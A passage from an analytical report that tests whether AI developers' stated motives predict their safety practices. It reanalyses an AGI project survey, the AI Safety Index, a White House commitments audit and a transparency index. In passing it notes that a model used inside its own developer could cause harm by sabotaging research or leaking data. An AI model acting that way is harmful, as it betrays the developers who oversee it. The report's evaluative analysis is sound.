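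Academic projects were more likely than corporate ones to be coded "active," meaning they had dedicated safety efforts, so this category doesn't support that conclusion. Corporate projects were more likely to be engaged with safety only if those coded "moderate" are also counted. Ten of the 19 engaged corporate projects were moderate, and all four projects coded "dismissive" were corporate.

The mix of goals also depends heavily on where researchers look for projects. Among Baum's original 45 projects, recoded by the later rules, intellectual goals outnumbered humanitarian ones by 23 to 19. When Fitzgerald and colleagues applied their wider search to 2017 as well, humanitarian goals led by 33 to 28. Most of the apparent shift toward humanitarian goals therefore comes from searching sources like Crunchbase, which lists companies, and not from projects changing their goals.

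### Whether the difference could be chance

The odds of engagement with safety were 11 to 9 for projects with purely humanitarian goals and 4 to 7 for projects with purely intellectual goals. The humanitarian projects therefore had about twice the odds of engaging with safety (an odds ratio of 2.1).

Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.46 for that result. If goals had nothing to do with safety and the 15 "engaged" labels were distributed at random among the 31 projects, a result at least as improbable as the real one would occur about 46% of the time. A 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.5 to 10, which is compatible with anything from a moderate effect in the opposite direction to a very large one. A study would need about 110 projects in each group, far more than the whole field contained, to have an 80% chance of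 detecting a true difference between 55% and 36%.

If only active projects count, the comparison is seven of 20 against three of 11, and p rises to 1. Comparing all 38 projects that stated any humanitarian goal with the 34 that did not gives 50% against 32% (p = 0.16).

Project size also affects the comparison. Seven of the 20 humanitarian projects were in the smallest category, often the work of one or two people, and only one of those seven engaged with safety. Without the smallest projects, the gap widens to ten of 13 humanitarian projects against four of ten intellectual ones (p = 0.10). This is the most favorable result for the idea that goals matter, but it comes from one of several ways to divide the same data, and anyone who tries enough of them will find a suggestive result by chance.

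Changing how a single project is coded can shift the result about as much. Fitzgerald and colleagues coded DeepMind as humanitarian because it spoke of helping humanity with its greatest challenges. It also spoke of scientific discovery, and its early aim of solving intelligence would make it an intellectual project. Recoding it as intellectual would cut the gap from 19 percentage points to 11.

The survey also offers almost no way to tell whether a difference in safety engagement came from a project's goals or from the type of institution where its staff worked. Only one purely academic project had purely humanitarian goals, and only three purely corporate projects had purely intellectual ones. Within companies, eight of 14 humanitarian projects engaged with safety, compared with one of those three intellectual projects.

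### Nine projects with military connections

Fitzgerald and colleagues also recorded any link to armed forces, however slight. They found nine projects with one, eight of which stated intellectual goals.

| Project | Host | Military connection | Stated goals | Safety engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-R | Carnegie Mellon University | US military laboratories among its collaborators | Intellectual | Unspecified |
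| China Brain Project | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Partnership with a military medical academy | Humanitarian, intellectual | Unspecified |
| CLARION | Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute | US Navy and Army research funding | Intellectual | Unspecified |
| Cyc | Cycorp, a company | $25 million contract to analyze terrorism | Humanitarian | Active |
| Leabra | University of California, Davis | US Navy and Army research funding | Intellectual | Active |
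| LIDA | University of Memphis | Earlier system that helped the US Navy assign jobs | Humanitarian, intellectual | Active |
| Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Joint paper with a military medical academy | Intellectual | Unspecified |
| Sigma | University of Southern California | US Army, Navy and Air Force research funding | Intellectual, transhumanist | Unspecified |
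| Soar | University of Michigan and a spinoff company | Spinoff serves US military laboratories | Intellectual | Unspecified |

Three of the nine projects (33%) were active on safety, compared with 15 of the other 63 (24%). Including projects that were moderate on safety leaves the nine at 33% but raises the others to 43%. Nine projects are too few for either difference to mean much.

A military connection does not imply a national-security motive, and no project in the survey gave military advantage as its goal. Most of the nine projects with military connections were university groups that received research grants, and Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that the projects and their hosts, not the armed forces, had set the goals. They also warned that a serious military program might well be secret. The table is therefore better evidence of how universities fund basic research than of how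 defense programs, then or now, treat safety.

### Comparing statements with statements

The survey's main weakness is that it coded "engagement on safety" mostly from what projects said. None of the 31 projects in the main comparison dismissed safety concerns, and every project that wasn't coded as engaged was coded as unspecified. The gap between 55% and 36% therefore reflects only how often the coders found a relevant statement or paper. A company with a large website gives coders more to find than a professor with a page of publications, even if their safety practices are the same.

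Projects were rated "active" on very different evidence. GoodAI, a Czech company, reported having a dedicated safety team, and DeepMind and OpenAI were doing joint research on long-term safety. Cyc was rated active because a partner's website said its software logically justifies its conclusions, which would increase trust. The company Cognitive Science & Solutions earned the same rating by describing its AI as trustworthy, explainable, reliable and repeatable. Yet Mauhn, a Belgian company whose motto was about ethics and safety, was rated only "moderate".

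The coders weren't always consistent about parent companies either. They rated the safety engagement of Facebook's CommAI project as moderate because Facebook had helped found the Partnership on AI, an industry group that expressed concern about safety. Microsoft had also helped found the group, but they coded Microsoft Research AI's engagement as unspecified. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers might interpret the same material differently.

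On a fairly generous reading of the appendix, eight of the 18 active ratings cite a research paper, a safety team or joint research. The other ten cite only what the project or a partner said about the project. The result reverses if only the first eight count as active. Three of the 11 intellectual projects then qualify (27%), compared with two of the 20 humanitarian ones (10%). By institution, four of the 13 academic projects and two of the 42 corporate ones qualify.

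This stricter count is also biased, because academics publish papers for a living while a company may keep its safety work private. The difference by goals could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32). Still, the relationship between motive and safety shouldn't change direction depending on whether a web page counts as evidence, as it does in this survey.

The survey also cannot show whether a safety motive predicts safety practices, because it counts the motive as a practice. Its list of goals does not include safety, so a project that existed to make AGI safe received credit for that under safety engagement instead. The survey classified OpenAI as active on safety partly because it promised to build safe AGI, and Big Mother, a British nonprofit, partly because its mission was to build a "maximally-safe" machine.

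The coders could check one item in the survey for themselves, which was whether a project had put source code online. Nine of the 11 purely intellectual projects had done so (82%), compared with eight of the 20 purely humanitarian ones (40%). With a p-value of 0.06, this is stronger evidence of a difference than anything in the safety data, but universities' habit of sharing code could explain it as easily as motive.

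A scientific motive may well predict that a project publishes its code, but publishing code may not improve safety. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that open code could tighten a race to build AGI. If Bostrom is right, openness is not a safety practice. Fitzgerald and colleagues also cite Ben Goertzel, the leader of two of the surveyed projects, who favored open code because he feared the concentration of wealth in large corporations.

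### Changes since 2020

Of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute now grades, only OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had a project among the 72. Fitzgerald and colleagues also checked Alibaba and found no AGI work there. Bloomberg's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025) describes AGI as a once-fringe idea that has become a rallying cry for leading laboratories. Many projects on the 2020 list were small experiments in imitating human reasoning, with no product that could do much harm. They had little reason to test for dangerous abilities or to release anything in stages, so the survey did not cover either.

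Later studies have covered parts of what the 72-project survey covered. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports how far 51 experts, out of 92 contacted, agreed with 50 statements about what AGI developers should do. Their answers help define good practice, but the study doesn't cover each developer's goals.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) resembles the survey more closely because it records what each developer says about preventing catastrophe. It lists no such strategy for Meta, only signs that the company had begun to engage with the topic, including a promise by its chief executive to be "rigorous" about the risks. Under the 2020 rules, Meta would probably be rated moderate, the same rating its CommAI project received five years earlier. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026)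 reported on the July 2026 edition of the institute's wider index, which uses expert grades instead of categories.

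## Expert grades of nine leading companies

The AI Safety Index covers only nine companies, but in more detail than the 2020 survey, which had little evidence on each of its many projects. For the July 2026 edition, the index's fourth, the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers about 85 pages of evidence on the companies. The institute still listed that edition as current on its website in early December 2026.

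### How the reviewers graded

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, on 37 indicators in six domains. They used system cards, research papers, benchmark results and news reports, and sent each company a questionnaire. Seven experts, most of them university researchers, then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best.

The reviewers graded against written standards, not on a curve. In risk assessment, for example, a C means that a company's tests are partial and of uneven quality, and an F means that it has no credible tests. Reviewers could choose how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domains into an overall score. An A is worth 4 points, a C 2 points and an F nothing. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much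 the reviewers disagreed.

| Company | Stated motive | Forum member | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safety | Yes | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | Safety | Yes | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Scientific | Yes | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | Commercial | Yes | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Commercial | No | 0.88 | F | D- | D |
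| Alibaba | Commercial | No | 0.87 | F | D- | D |
| xAI | Scientific | No | 0.65 | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | Scientific | No | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Commercial | No | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

Risk assessment is the domain closest to evaluation depth, and information sharing is closest to disclosure. The other three domains are current harms, governance, and "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No domain measures release staging or model security.

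Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D+ in existential safety. *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025) reports that the previous edition described the practices of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Meta as "far short of emerging global standards". A safety motive has not been enough to satisfy these reviewers, but it could still predict which companies do better than others.

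The grades are also somewhat out of date. For example, the reviewers assessed Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.7, not on Fable 5, which the company released in June.

### Scores by stated motive

The two companies with a safety motive have an average grade of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for the three with a scientific motive and 0.85 for the four with a commercial motive. These averages and the percentages below are this report's own calculations from nine cases. The institute does not classify companies by motive.

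Motive accounts for about 65% of the variance in the scores, which is one measure of how well it predicts them. The average score is 1.27, and the squared distances of the companies' scores from that average add up to 5.72. Replacing each company's score with the average for its motive and repeating the calculation gives 3.74, of which 2.86 comes from the two safety companies. Dividing 3.74 by 5.72 gives the 65%.

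With so few companies, even random groups of two, three and four would account for 25% of the variation in grades on average. Of the 1,260 ways to divide the nine companies into groups of those sizes, 63 (5%) account for at least as much as the grouping by stated motive.

The result also depends heavily on how OpenAI is classified, and its motive is uncertain. If OpenAI counts as commercial, motive accounts for only 38% of the variance. If OpenAI keeps its original group and Google DeepMind moves to the safety group because it promises to build AI "responsibly", motive accounts for 87%. Both changes are defensible, so the relationship can be weak or very strong with the same scores.

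Anthropic and OpenAI are not independent cases either. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, bringing ideas about how to test and release models. The companies still have close research ties, and the Future of Life Institute notes that they jointly mentor young safety researchers in one training program. Their similar scores could reflect this shared history as much as a shared motive, in which case the safety group contains closer to one observation than two.

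Hardin (2025), in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*, reported that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind in the index's second edition, in July 2025. Neither company's coded motive had changed.

The grades of the companies with a scientific motive vary widely. Google DeepMind scored 2.01, xAI 0.65 and DeepSeek 0.47. The 1.54-point gap between Google DeepMind and DeepSeek is larger than the gap between the averages of the safety and scientific groups. Their safety testing also differed. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro for risks involving biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, misalignment and manipulation, and gave outside testers access to the model with safety filters off. xAI published results from a few tests, none of them on automated AI research. The institute found no published tests of this kind for DeepSeek's V4.

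A company's goal of understanding the universe or the nature of intelligence does not by itself indicate which of these records it has. Without Google DeepMind, the scientific companies average 0.56, less than the commercial ones.

### Forum membership and other explanations

The four highest-scoring companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, are also the four that the institute names as members of the Frontier Model Forum. They average 2.07, against 0.64 for the other five. If membership were unrelated to the scores, the chance of the four members taking the top four places would be one in 126. Membership accounts for 79% of the variance in scores, more than motive does, although it sorts the companies into two groups and motive sorts them into three.

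The table below compares several groupings. The risk assessment figures use the institute's conversion of letter grades into points, so they don't reflect any differences between companies with the same letter.

| Grouping of the nine companies | Share of variance in overall score | Share of variance in risk assessment grade | Average for random groups of the same sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive, as coded | 65% | 56% | 25% |
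| Motive, with OpenAI as commercial | 38% | 22% | 25% |
| Motive, with Google DeepMind as safety | 87% | 84% | 25% |
| Forum membership | 79% | 88% | 12.5% |
| US-owned or not | 51% | 76% | 12.5% |
| Answered the institute's survey or not | 61% | 52% | 12.5% |

Forum membership predicts the risk assessment grade particularly well, plausibly because members can share the cost of expensive tests that other companies would have to arrange by themselves. For example, the Forum coordinated and partly paid for a randomized trial by Panoplia Laboratories. The trial measured whether AI models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with laboratory work relevant to biological weapons, compared with using only the internet.

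But a company's motive may partly explain its membership, because a company that worries about dangerous AI has a good reason to join an association that works on safety. If it joins for that reason and then tests more because it is a member, its motive has caused the extra testing, and comparing members only with each other would hide that effect. Google and Meta joined without a stated safety motive, but Anthropic and OpenAI may have joined for different reasons.

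Grades still differ by motive among Forum members. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have a safety motive, average 2.47, while Google DeepMind and Meta average 1.67. With only four companies, though, the two with a safety motive would take the top two places by chance one time in six. The same comparison isn't possible among non-members because none has a safety motive.

The Forum result is also less stable than it looks. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition, which graded eight companies, motive accounted for 77% of the variance in scores and Forum membership for 58%. By July, membership accounted for more than motive, though no company's coded motive had changed. Meta scored 1.10 in December, slightly below xAI and Z.ai. By July it had risen to 1.32, while xAI had fallen from 1.17 to 0.65 and Z.ai from 1.12 to 0.88. Meta was already a member in December, so membership can't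 explain its improvement. The reviewers credited Meta with a fuller safety framework and a change of attitude after new leaders took over its AI work.

The effects of size and technical level are harder to separate from the effect of membership. The Forum's members include some of the richest companies in the world and most of those with the strongest models. A laboratory with a weaker model has less to test for. The institute chose companies mainly by their position on a public ranking of models in April 2026, but kept DeepSeek for one more edition after it dropped out of the top ten. DeepSeek's low score may partly reflect a lack of resources, but that explanation doesn't fit xAI, which had ample money and published little.

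The companies also face different national laws. China requires companies to register their algorithms and assess the security of AI services before launch, but has no binding rule on tests for the catastrophic abilities that the index emphasizes. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese law and suggested that Chinese companies make fewer voluntary promises partly because regulators there have different expectations. The reviewers decided how much allowance to make for this. Mistral, a French company subject to European rules, came last, so Chinese law can't explain the whole gap between American companies and the rest.

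### What the grades reward

Besides the indicators on company purpose and leaders' public warnings, others also reward what a company says or signs. In the information sharing domain, one indicator covers whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another covers whether anyone from the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The institute organized that statement. Further indicators cover voluntary agreements a company has signed.

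Signatures on the statement on superintelligence favor the safety companies less than one might expect. Six employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI signed it, but none of the three companies' leaders did. Of the nine companies' chief executives, only Peng Zhang of Z.ai, a company with a commercial motive, signed. Counting safety-minded gestures would therefore not always put Anthropic first.

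The survey matters more. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it and took the top five places, though Z.ai finished just 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba, which didn't answer. Answering gives reviewers more evidence of good practice, so it could raise a company's grades in several domains. But careful companies may also be more willing to answer. xAI skipped the survey for the first time in this edition and its score fell sharply, although reviewers had other complaints, including that its Grok model made sexualized images of real people.

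Forum membership also counts slightly, but directly, toward the grades. Under incident reporting, the institute credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta with belonging to the Forum's agreement to share information about threats. This makes the 79% figure slightly circular, just as indicators of company purpose and public warnings make the 65% figure circular.

Comparing Anthropic with Google DeepMind shows where the safety companies gain their advantage. Both are large Forum members with leading models. When the grades are converted into points, Anthropic's total across the six domains is 3.6 points higher than Google DeepMind's.

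| Domain | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | 0.0 |
| Existential safety | D+ | D | 0.3 |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | 0.6 |
| Current harms | B- | C | 0.7 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C | 0.7 |
| Governance | B | C- | 1.3 |

More than a third of the difference comes from governance, where the reviewers considered legal structure and whistleblower protection, and none comes from risk assessment. This is roughly what we would expect if a safety motive affected documents and institutions more than testing.

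The letter grades may hide a small real difference in testing. The Future of Life Institute placed Google DeepMind slightly behind because its system cards give less detail. In December, the institute had given Anthropic and OpenAI a B for risk assessment and Google DeepMind a C+. One possible reason for the decline in Anthropic's grade is that it ran controlled trials with people for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7. In July, none of the nine companies reported such a trial for the model under review, and none had an independent expert check its safety evaluations.

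By the companies' own accounts, Meta, a commercial company, did better than OpenAI, a safety company, on the timing of outside testing. Meta told the institute that outside testers finished their work before it put Muse Spark, its newest model, into broad internal use. OpenAI said that outside testing of GPT-5.5 ended only after a period of broad internal use. The timing matters because a model can cause harm inside the company that built it, for instance by sabotaging research or leaking data.

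Disclosure fits the stated motives better. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only two of the nine that publish a detailed specification of how their models should behave, and the only two with a public whistleblowing policy. Anyone can check this by looking for the documents. The pattern has an exception, though, because xAI and Anthropic publish many of the instructions they give their deployed models, while OpenAI doesn't.

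### The institute's own position

The Future of Life Institute, which grades the companies, also campaigns for AI regulation. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign across the United States. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a youth organization that also campaigns for regulation. Another, David Krueger, initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The institute says that it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but it evidently didn't exclude people with public positions on AI.

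This affects the information-sharing grades most clearly. To earn an A, a company has to advocate stronger safety and accountability standards, both in public and to legislators. Anthropic endorsed safety bills in California and Illinois, while industry groups representing Google opposed both. Supporting a law that will bind the company itself is arguably better evidence of a sincere motive than a mission statement. But supporting a law is not disclosure, and a company could publish everything about its models while opposing every bill the institute supports.

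However, the reviewers also criticized their apparent favorites. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its promises had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Others objected to its lack of an independent audit and its military work. If the panel were simply rewarding companies that share its concerns, its comments about Anthropic, whose leaders talk most about catastrophe, would probably be warmer.

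The Future of Life Institute warns that stated commitments are a poor guide to practice, and it names Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI but not Anthropic. Elsewhere, however, it observes that Anthropic's public warnings have become sharper while its own promises have become weaker, which is also a gap between statements and conduct.

The companies responded mainly through their survey answers, which the institute published in full and which mostly defend their procedures. Google DeepMind, for example, says it checks outside testers for independence and never makes payment depend on their conclusions. OpenAI says much the same about payment. Mistral did not answer the survey, but its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics" and suspects some large companies of using them to win rules that would shut out smaller rivals. If he is right, a low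 grade for ignoring those risks reflects a disagreement about what is dangerous as well as a lack of care.

Benchmarks from other organizations offer a partial check on the panel's judgment. Each benchmark below is scored from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Meta has no results on any of them.

| Company | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| OpenAI | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
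| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| xAI | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Mistral | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

HELM Safety combines five tests of harmful or biased answers, AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that break laws or company policies, and TrustLLM covers broader qualities such as truthfulness and privacy. As a group, the two safety companies have the best average on all three benchmarks. But Alibaba has the best score on HELM Safety and Z.ai has the best on AIR-Bench, and both companies have a commercial motive and an F for risk assessment.

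Law and commerce can explain why their models behave well, even if the companies have no special concern for safety. Chinese rules require AI services to refuse certain requests, and business customers everywhere dislike models that embarrass them. These pressures give companies less reason to look for rare and catastrophic abilities, and the gap between Alibaba and Anthropic is widest in that search.

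### Whether safety frameworks rank by motive

Safety frameworks deserve a separate look because they are the documents in which a company turns a general concern about danger into rules. SaferAI, a nonprofit that has assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, developed the four indicators that the institute uses for this domain and supplied much of the evidence. The institute's reviewers did all the grading. The indicators ask:

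- whether a company searches systematically for risks
- whether it translates the risks it will tolerate into measurable thresholds
- whether it has adequate safeguards for when a model reaches a threshold
- who is responsible for decisions, and who checks them

Five of the nine companies have published a framework. Anthropic's received a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C- and xAI's a D. The safety companies have the highest grades, as their motive would suggest, but each of the top three grades is only one step above the next. Scientific motives again predict little, since Meta's grade falls between those of Google DeepMind and xAI, the two companies with such motives.

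Whether a company has a safety framework seems to depend more on where it is based than on its stated reason for building AI. All five companies with a framework are American-owned, and the four without one are Chinese or French. Two of those four, Z.ai and Mistral, had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. New laws in California, New York and Illinois refer to such frameworks. Even if law mainly determines which companies write a framework, motive may still affect how good it is.

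The reviewers found Anthropic's safety framework the most detailed. It defines its terms, describes how people might misuse a model, sorts risks into levels and makes a named officer responsible. They praised Google DeepMind for linking levels of danger to levels of security, and Meta for its analysis of threats. They criticized OpenAI for letting its leaders override its internal safety advisers, and xAI for not saying who makes decisions, which they thought left its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

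The companies differ less in their weaknesses than in their strengths. Thresholds are rarely numerical in any of the frameworks, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a model has crossed one. Independent oversight is weak everywhere, although Anthropic has committed to some outside review. The four Forum members have also loosened earlier promises to pause development, whatever their stated reasons for building AI.

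Even a detailed framework shows only what a company plans to do. Anthropic and Meta report that they have put most of their frameworks into practice, while the institute lists those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. If this account is right, Anthropic, a safety company, and Meta, a commercial one, are furthest along, but the institute could not verify it.

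## Checklist audits of promises and disclosure

A checklist audit is more mechanical than the AI Safety Index, whose experts weighed each company's record and gave it a grade. Researchers write a list of yes-or-no items, search public documents for evidence on each one, and count the yeses, so anyone who doubts a score can look up the item and the document behind it. Researchers still have to use judgment to choose the items and decide what counts as a yes. The items usually carry equal weight, so a company can earn as much credit for paying outsiders who report flaws as for testing whether its model helps people build biological weapons.

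Two large audits cover enough companies to compare them by stated motive. Safety-motivated companies come first in one and score almost exactly the average in the other.

### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), model security and public reporting. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 items and checked what the 16 companies had themselves published about them by the end of 2024. They did not use leaks or news reports.

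Two scorers separately scored all 480 company-item pairs. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. That is only moderate agreement, since two people answering at random with the same share of yeses would agree about half the time. Vague commitments caused much of the disagreement. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

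The table shows ten of the 16 companies. Its last column counts only the 19 items on red-teaming, information sharing, model security, rewards for reporting flaws, and public reporting. The other 11 items cover watermarks, research on social risks, and contributions to society such as education.

| Company | Stated motive | Forum member | All 30 items | 19 items closest to safety practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
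| OpenAI | Safety | Yes | 83.3% | 84% |
| Anthropic | Safety | Yes | 80.0% | 95% |
| Google | Scientific (as Google DeepMind) | Yes | 76.7% | 68% |
| Microsoft | Commercial | Yes | 73.3% | 68% |
| Amazon | Commercial | Yes | 66.7% | 63% |
| Meta | Commercial | Yes | 66.7% | 58% |
| Inflection | Safety | No | 36.7% | 26% |
| Scale AI | Commercial | No | 36.7% | 26% |
| Palantir | Commercial | No | 36.7% | 21% |
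| Apple | Commercial | No | 13.3% | 11% |

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies, and membership accounts for about three quarters of the variance in scores. Members earned points on two items largely for belonging, because the Forum is a channel for sharing information about risks. Excluding those two items, members still averaged 73% and the other companies 42%.

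Early signatories also scored higher, with the July 2023 group averaging 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. But that group consists of the Forum's six members and Inflection, which scored below the September average. With only one early signatory outside the Forum, the audit can't separate the effect of signing early from the effect of membership.

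### Microsoft, Inflection and two defense suppliers

Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two of 16 places, which would happen by chance one time in 120. But Microsoft, a company with a commercial motive, finished only two items behind Anthropic. Microsoft missed five items on red-teaming, information sharing and public reporting, where Anthropic got full marks, but it made up three of them with work on privacy, AI training for students and workers, and research on problems such as disease and climate change.

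On the 19 items closest to safety practice, Anthropic's lead over Microsoft grows from 7 percentage points to 26. These items were chosen after the scores were known, so this is weak evidence by itself. But two of the items that separate the companies are substantial. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, direct access to their models. They were also the only companies whose red-teaming covered every type of risk named in the commitments.

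Inflection AI, the maker of the chatbot Pi, doesn't fit this pattern. In *The precautionary principle*, its statement on signing the commitments, the company wrote that "safety is at the heart of our mission" and gave this as a reason for its founding. That meets the definition of a safety motive more clearly than anything in OpenAI's recent documents. Inflection is also a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic, and in *An Inflection point* it linked that choice to a "safety-first approach".

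Inflection AI also promised, in *Our Policy on Frontier Safety*, that an advanced model would have to pass evaluations and red-teaming by outsiders before any public launch. Wang and colleagues found no public evidence for any of the three red-teaming items or any of the three on model security. Inflection did earn one point that both Anthropic and OpenAI missed, for giving real authority to the staff who deal with abuse of its products.

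If Inflection counts as a safety company, the three safety companies average 66.7%, and about one in ten randomly chosen groups of three would do at least as well. A safety motive then explains about an eighth of the variance instead of about a third. Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff in March 2024, so by the end of that year Inflection was a much smaller business with different plans. That may explain the missing documents, but it also shows that a company can keep a mission statement after the people who wrote it leave.

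Inflection's published score is the same as those of Palantir and Scale AI, which both sell to armed forces and intelligence agencies. Of the companies in the audit, these two come closest to having a national-security motive. The scorers assessed Scale AI on Donovan, a product for planning military and intelligence operations. Although Scale AI tests other developers' models and helped create a benchmark of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction, Wang and colleagues found no published safety evaluations or internal red-teaming of Donovan. Some of that work may be secret, and the audit has no way to count it.

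### Model security and the meaning of silence

Wang and colleagues give two averages for model security, 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The item-by-item tables in the full version show that the difference comes from Palantir. The scorers gave it all three security points by default because it does not develop frontier models. The 22.9% average includes those points, and counting them as zero gives 16.7%. They are also why Palantir's score is 36.7% in the main text but 46.7% in the tables. The lower figures are better measures of what companies have published, because the default points are not based on any document.

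Other items also didn't apply to some of the companies. Half of the 16 don't make models that produce images or audio, so they got all four watermarking points automatically. Without the items that don't apply, Palantir has evidence for seven of 23 (30%) and Inflection for seven of 26 (27%). The two are therefore about level, but their published scores overstate how much evidence there is for either.

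Among companies that develop advanced models, the security results don't closely follow motive. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each had evidence for two of the three items, while Google and Amazon each had evidence for one. Anthropic was the only developer to document a program against insider threats. Meta had evidence for none of the items, but it was publishing the weights of its main models at the time, so it had less to protect.

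A company could score zero here without breaking its promise, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Secrecy can also be sensible, since a detailed account of who can access a model's weights would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but they point out that for each of the three items, at least one company disclosed enough to earn the point. So some disclosure must be compatible with good security, unless those companies were careless.

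Later evidence suggests that companies often had safeguards they hadn't disclosed. By late 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index disclosed how they protected their main model's weights from theft. Wan and colleagues, who run the index, attribute the improvement partly to their own requests for information. The two audits cover different companies, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, it seems unlikely that so many developers had no protection before the researchers asked about it.

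### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The index tests disclosure more broadly, with 100 items ranging from training data and energy use to risk tests and rules for users. Two scorers judged every item and agreed on 89.4% of them, noticeably more than in the White House audit. The average score in the 2025 edition was 40.7. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. Stanford CRFM had not released a 2026 edition by early December, and *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) still presents these results as the latest.

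Anthropic and OpenAI together average 40.5, almost the same as the average for the whole group. The table compares motive with other ways of dividing the 13 companies. It counts AI21 Labs, IBM, Midjourney and Writer as commercial, along with Alibaba, Amazon, Meta and Mistral.

| Grouping | Average scores | Share of variance | Average share for random groups of the same sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business model | Business customers 68.0; both kinds 30.3; consumers 22.5 | 63% | 17% |
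| Author of the company's report | Company 54.1; index team 25.0 | 39% | 8% |
| Weights of main model | Open 50.0; closed 34.9 | 10% | 8% |
| Stated motive | Commercial 45.1; safety 40.5; scientific 29.0 | 8% | 17% |
| EU code of practice | Signed 45.0; not signed 33.8 | 6% | 8% |
| Frontier Model Forum | Members 38.4; others 42.1 | 1% | 8% |

Grouping companies by stated motive explains less of the variance in index scores than random grouping would on average. Forum membership explains most of the variance in the White House audit but almost none in the index, where all five members scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

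Open weights and the EU code matter less than the group averages suggest. Of the five open-weight developers, IBM scored 95 and AI21 Labs scored 66, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all scored below the average for closed developers. A company can evidently let anyone download a model while disclosing little about how the model was made or tested.

The code of practice sets out a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories' 11-point advantage shrinks to 4 points without IBM, and the signatories counted include xAI, which signed only part of the code. Wan and colleagues doubt that the code had affected anyone's transparency yet, because it appeared while the scoring was under way.

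### Why selling to businesses might encourage disclosure

Business model is the best predictor in the table. Wan and colleagues sorted developers by whether they serve consumers, businesses or both, counting a developer's own consumer app as serving consumers and a paid service for programmers as serving businesses. The four that sell only to businesses are IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon.

The difference may come from the customers. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, including lawsuits over its training data, so it has reason to ask how the developer built it. Someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday rarely asks. IBM advertises its models to companies partly as trustworthy, and disclosure helps support that claim.

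I would not read too much into four companies, and Amazon scored only 39.

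## Testing and staging at release

A release is a single decision made on a known date, whereas grades and audits combine many small ones, and delaying a release usually costs the developer money. In 2026 several developers faced nearly the same release decision. Each had built a model that was very good at finding security flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. People who repair software need that skill as much as attackers do, so each developer had to decide who should get the model first, on what terms, and after how much testing.

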